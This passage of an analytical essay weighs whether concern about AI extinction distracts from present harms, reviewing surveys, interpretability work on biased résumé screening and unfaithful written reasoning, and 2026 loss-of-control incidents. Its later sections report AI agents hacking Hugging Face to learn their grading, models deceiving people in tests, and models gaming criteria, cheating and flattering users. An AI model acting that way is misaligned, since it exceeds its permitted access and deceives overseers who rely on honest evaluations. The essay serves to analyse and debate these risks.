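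The only significant change is a rise. Ratings fell only in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses significance. That result is serious as possible evidence of distraction, but the larger third study did not repeat it. Judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the third study is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because half the people in the second were British and each participant in it rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

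In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harms include human extinction.

So reading a few headlines about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or job loss. Hoes put this more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Five headlines is little exposure, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of similar news. The finding also does not show that headlines about bias leave concern about extinction intact.

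The experiments also measured what people think of a harm when asked about it in a survey, not how often they think about it unprompted. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic as attention to and worry about the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. Similarly, people might remain as worried as ever about biased algorithms while editors and legislators spent their time on superintelligence, and a survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would not detect that shift in attention.

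### Advocates, lawmakers and budgets

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton known for criticising inflated claims about AI, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguishes between distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He doesn't think distraction has hurt the coalitions either. Since Biden's order in 2023, he says, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

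Narayanan's view carries some weight because he used to hold the opposite one, but it is a judgement based on examples, and critics have examples too. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship, funded by the effective altruist organisation Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship shows that people worried about future risk had access to an important lawmaker, but Loi, Müller and Spielkamp don't say what his office neglected as a result, which they would need to do to show distraction.

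*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, calls the question contested. It treats the experiments as evidence that worry about future AI doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That seems right. Answering the open question would require records of how particular agencies, legislatures and newsrooms divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent topic, compared with similar bodies where it did not.

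Extinction risk may also not compete very strongly with present harms for public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank where one of them works, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that reduce its risks more broadly, which would give people who fear superintelligence their own reason to want more discussion of jobs.

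## Whether present and future dangers are one problem

Even if worry about future AI takes no attention away from present harms, the two could still be separate problems. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander writes that controlling today's weak AI matters in itself and is also "a trial run" for controlling stronger systems. But later in the post he calls the case for concern about superintelligence "fundamentally different" from all the other reasons to worry about AI. If it is, it is unclear how much practice on weak systems could teach us about controlling stronger ones.

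### The trial run and the new actor

Alexander supports the trial-run claim with two examples. One is the 2017 Asilomar conference, where, in his telling, leading researchers on present harms and on superintelligence drew up a joint agenda. The other is interpretability, the study of an AI system's inner workings to learn how it reaches its outputs. He says it can help explain how a parole algorithm makes its decisions, and could later help researchers find out whether an AGI is hiding its real goals.

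The Asilomar agenda is weak evidence that present and future dangers are one problem, because people can sign a joint agenda and then go back to their own work. Alexander thinks the agenda was more than public relations, but Narayanan says the two camps are generally unwilling to work together. Interpretability is a better example because researchers can test it.

Alexander compares AI with electricity, which also powers a police state's fences and cameras. In that case, people use a tool to do harm, which he calls "as old as dirt". He argues that superintelligence is different because it would be "an entirely new class of actor", with ethics that its makers only partly control.

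The claim that present and future AI dangers have different causes is compatible with the claim that the same methods could help with both. An X-ray can show both fractures and tumours, which have different causes. Similarly, interpretability could be useful against both biased algorithms and rogue superintelligence even if they have nothing else in common.

Alexander's contrast between people misusing technology and "technology misusing itself" doesn't fit his own example. If a court wants accurate parole scores and gets skewed ones, nobody has misused anything. The system is doing something its designers did not intend, which is closer to misalignment than to an electric fence. The surveillance of Uyghurs is more like Acemoglu's Corporation X, because the system does what its owner wants, and making it easier to control might only help the owner.

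The trial run is also less reliable if AGI would be a new actor. A parole algorithm doesn't try to mislead the people who inspect it, but an AGI with a concealed goal might. A method that works on the algorithm could therefore fail on the AGI, for the same reason Alexander worries about AGI.

### Interpretability and hiring bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried the method on a present harm, race and gender bias in hiring. They had language models screen 111 real résumés from information technology, changing the names so that the same candidate seemed to be Black or white, male or female. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

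The instructions worked with a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared in interview rates. In one open model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

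The bias consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Readers of Acemoglu's op-ed would probably have expected the opposite, since he wrote that algorithms inherit existing biases. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but when they removed it the gaps stayed about the same size. Nobody had asked the models for this bias, four different instructions had told them to avoid it, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

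Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' inner workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. Next they found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. While the model was reading a résumé, they replaced v with

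v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u. Suppose one group averages 2 along the race direction and the other averages 6, so that b is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 1.8, while everything at right angles to that direction stays as it was. The researchers made this edit in every layer, for gender as well as race.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the race direction from other material. Most models performed only slightly worse after the edit. Scores on a standard multiple-choice exam fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, the worst affected. Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, whose internals anyone can change. An employer who rents a commercial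 model would usually have to rely on the company that built it to make the edit.

This is good evidence for the half of Alexander's example that concerns present harms. The other half is harder, because the method requires knowing what to look for. Karvonen and Marks needed texts they could sort by race to find the race direction. Finding a concealed goal in the same way would require examples of the model with and without the goal, so somebody would first have to guess what the goal was.

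The study is also a trial run in a way Alexander didn't mention. Some researchers have proposed catching misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks tried this on the biased decisions and found no case where the reasoning mentioned race or gender. They looked closely at 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and again found nothing. A test on an ordinary present harm thus exposed a weakness in a method that people hope to use on much more dangerous systems. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard tasks, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer, than on résumés, where it can easily produce a plausible excuse.

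Researchers working on present harms and those working on future risks have borrowed each other's methods. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites interpretability as a tool that people first used on social harms and later adapted for existential ones. Karvonen and Marks took their editing technique from research on why models refuse requests and applied it to hiring.

### How present harms could add up

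Alexander and Acemoglu treat present harms and catastrophe as separate subjects and argue over how much attention each deserves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, deny that the two are separate. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one.

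Several of the harms in Acemoglu's op-ed could be risk factors. Social media algorithms that polarise voters and spread falsehoods make it harder for a country to agree on a response to climate change or to get people vaccinated in a pandemic worse than COVID-19. Rivalry between states over AI could make nuclear war more likely. It could also lead developers to neglect safety, and if they were still doing so when they built an AGI, a present problem would lead directly to the future risk that worries Alexander. Surveillance might lead to existential catastrophe without any further disaster, because Ord's definition of the term includes a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

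Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such paths are possible but don't estimate how likely any of them is. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, though they acknowledge that AI could be a powerful tool against the same catastrophes. We therefore can't conclude from their argument whether present AI raises or lowers the total risk.

Kasirzadeh goes further, contrasting two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing resources to pursue its own goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

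To illustrate, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Disinformation hinders attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

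Each step is easy enough to imagine, but the last one, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one, needs more support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which quickly became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but on the whole it suggests that the world can recover from one.

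The accumulative hypothesis still matters to the dispute, even for someone who thinks total collapse unlikely. The harms Acemoglu lists, which are lost jobs, surveillance and damaged democracy, are close to those that build up to collapse in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Acemoglu himself comes close to this view in a Project Syndicate column quoted by MIT News. He calls AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced" and says the main risk may be that it undermines people's ability to learn and share knowledge, rather than that machines will rule over us. If he is right, a person can fear for humanity's future without thinking about superintelligence.

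Kasirzadeh recommends different policies for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators monitor risks building up across the banking system.

### Distorted intelligence

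In 2021 the idea of AI as a new kind of actor was speculation about superintelligence, but by 2026 people had actual incidents to argue about. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the best known, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that models in the institute's tests tried to deceive real people without being told to.

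Acemoglu (2026), in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an essay for Project Syndicate, took up the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that the models are not too advanced but badly trained. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, such as completed tasks or satisfied users. Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), the Norwegian translation of the essay, gives his list of the results: models game the criteria, cheat, cover things up, flatter users and give wrong answers with too much confidence. The Hugging Face agents fit this description. Their logged reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but said that the task was otherwise impossible and that others were doing the same. (Here, unlike in the hiring tests, the written reasoning was revealing, as Karvonen and Marks's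 distinction between hard and easy tasks would suggest.)

Acemoglu also offers a more speculative explanation. Labs want one model to be good at programming, law and mathematics, so they keep adjusting the whole model to improve at each. He suspects every round of training adds skills but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, in ways nobody can predict. The result would be "a brittle house of cards" rather than a machine on its way to superintelligence. He compares it to a car with a powerful engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He admits nobody can be sure, because the models are complex and opaque.

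The first part of this diagnosis is fairly common. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* also says that reinforcement learning "naturally creates temptations for models to misbehave". Acemoglu adds a link to present harms. He writes that social media became harmful through the same haste and fixation on a few numbers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a similar comparison in 2022, describing algorithms that maximise time spent on a site as a form of "reward hacking" for the human mind. If this is correct, some present harms and some dangers from advanced AI share a cause as well as a method of study. Acemoglu, whom Alexander accused of setting one problem against the other, therefore connects them more closely than Alexander did.

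Acemoglu still separates the task of fitting AI to society's needs from that of keeping a superintelligent system under control. When people say that AI should follow human objectives, he asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The leaders of AI companies don't want the same things as American workers or people in poor countries. He calls both tasks important and says they need different kinds of measures. In the Norwegian text he even describes controlling superintelligence as the more pressing of the two, five years after telling readers to stop worrying about it. But he adds that he sees no convincing sign that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

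He is right that the measures differ. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu's latest book calls for AI tools that make workers more effective, a review of how governments tax capital gains and wages, and limits on the dominance of big technology companies. New tax rules would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, and better monitoring of agents won't raise wages. But slowing the race between companies could help with both problems.

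### Super and distorted

The economist Joshua Gans, a co-author of *Prediction Machines*, answered Acemoglu on X and collected the exchange on his blog as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu had asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans replied that the cases people fear are "super AND distorted intelligence", which he calls the traditional concern of AI safety research. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It is extremely good at pursuing the bad goal someone gave it, and it might kill everyone, without malice, because people could switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

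Gans is right about this. Bostrom's argument rests on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system can therefore be very capable and still have goals its makers didn't intend. Acemoglu could reply that a distorted system isn't truly intelligent. In the same exchange he defines intelligence as general-purpose, holistic and usually well adapted to its environment, and he points out that even plants and insects pursue goals. But this only affects what we call the system. It could still do harm without being intelligent in his sense, just as a swarm of locusts can eat a harvest.

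The house-of-cards theory makes one prediction that differs from Bostrom's. If Acemoglu is right, models should become less reliable as companies demand more of them, and might fail before they became powerful enough to threaten everyone. The Hugging Face incident doesn't support this reassuring prediction. The agents had the wrong aims but pursued them well enough to break into another company's systems.

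The incidents also lend some support to Alexander's claim about a new actor. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea behind this claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it like a separate species. Gans similarly points out that a human always chooses the objective a machine-learning system trains on. But choosing an objective doesn't settle everything the system will do to meet it, and Gans concedes that nobody can fully specify the agents' metrics. Alexander's description of an actor whose ethics we only partly control fits the agents quite well, even though they weren't superintelligent and needed no will of their own.

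Gans and Acemoglu disagree most about what to do. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains and handle it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop most experimentation and leave the rest to a few organisations, though he admits to a bias, since such rules would probably have blocked his own AI start-up. He would rather deal with problems after they appear, as societies do with badly behaved people. That approach suits a chatbot that flatters its users, and perhaps a break-in that investigators can trace and repair, but it doesn't work for a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.
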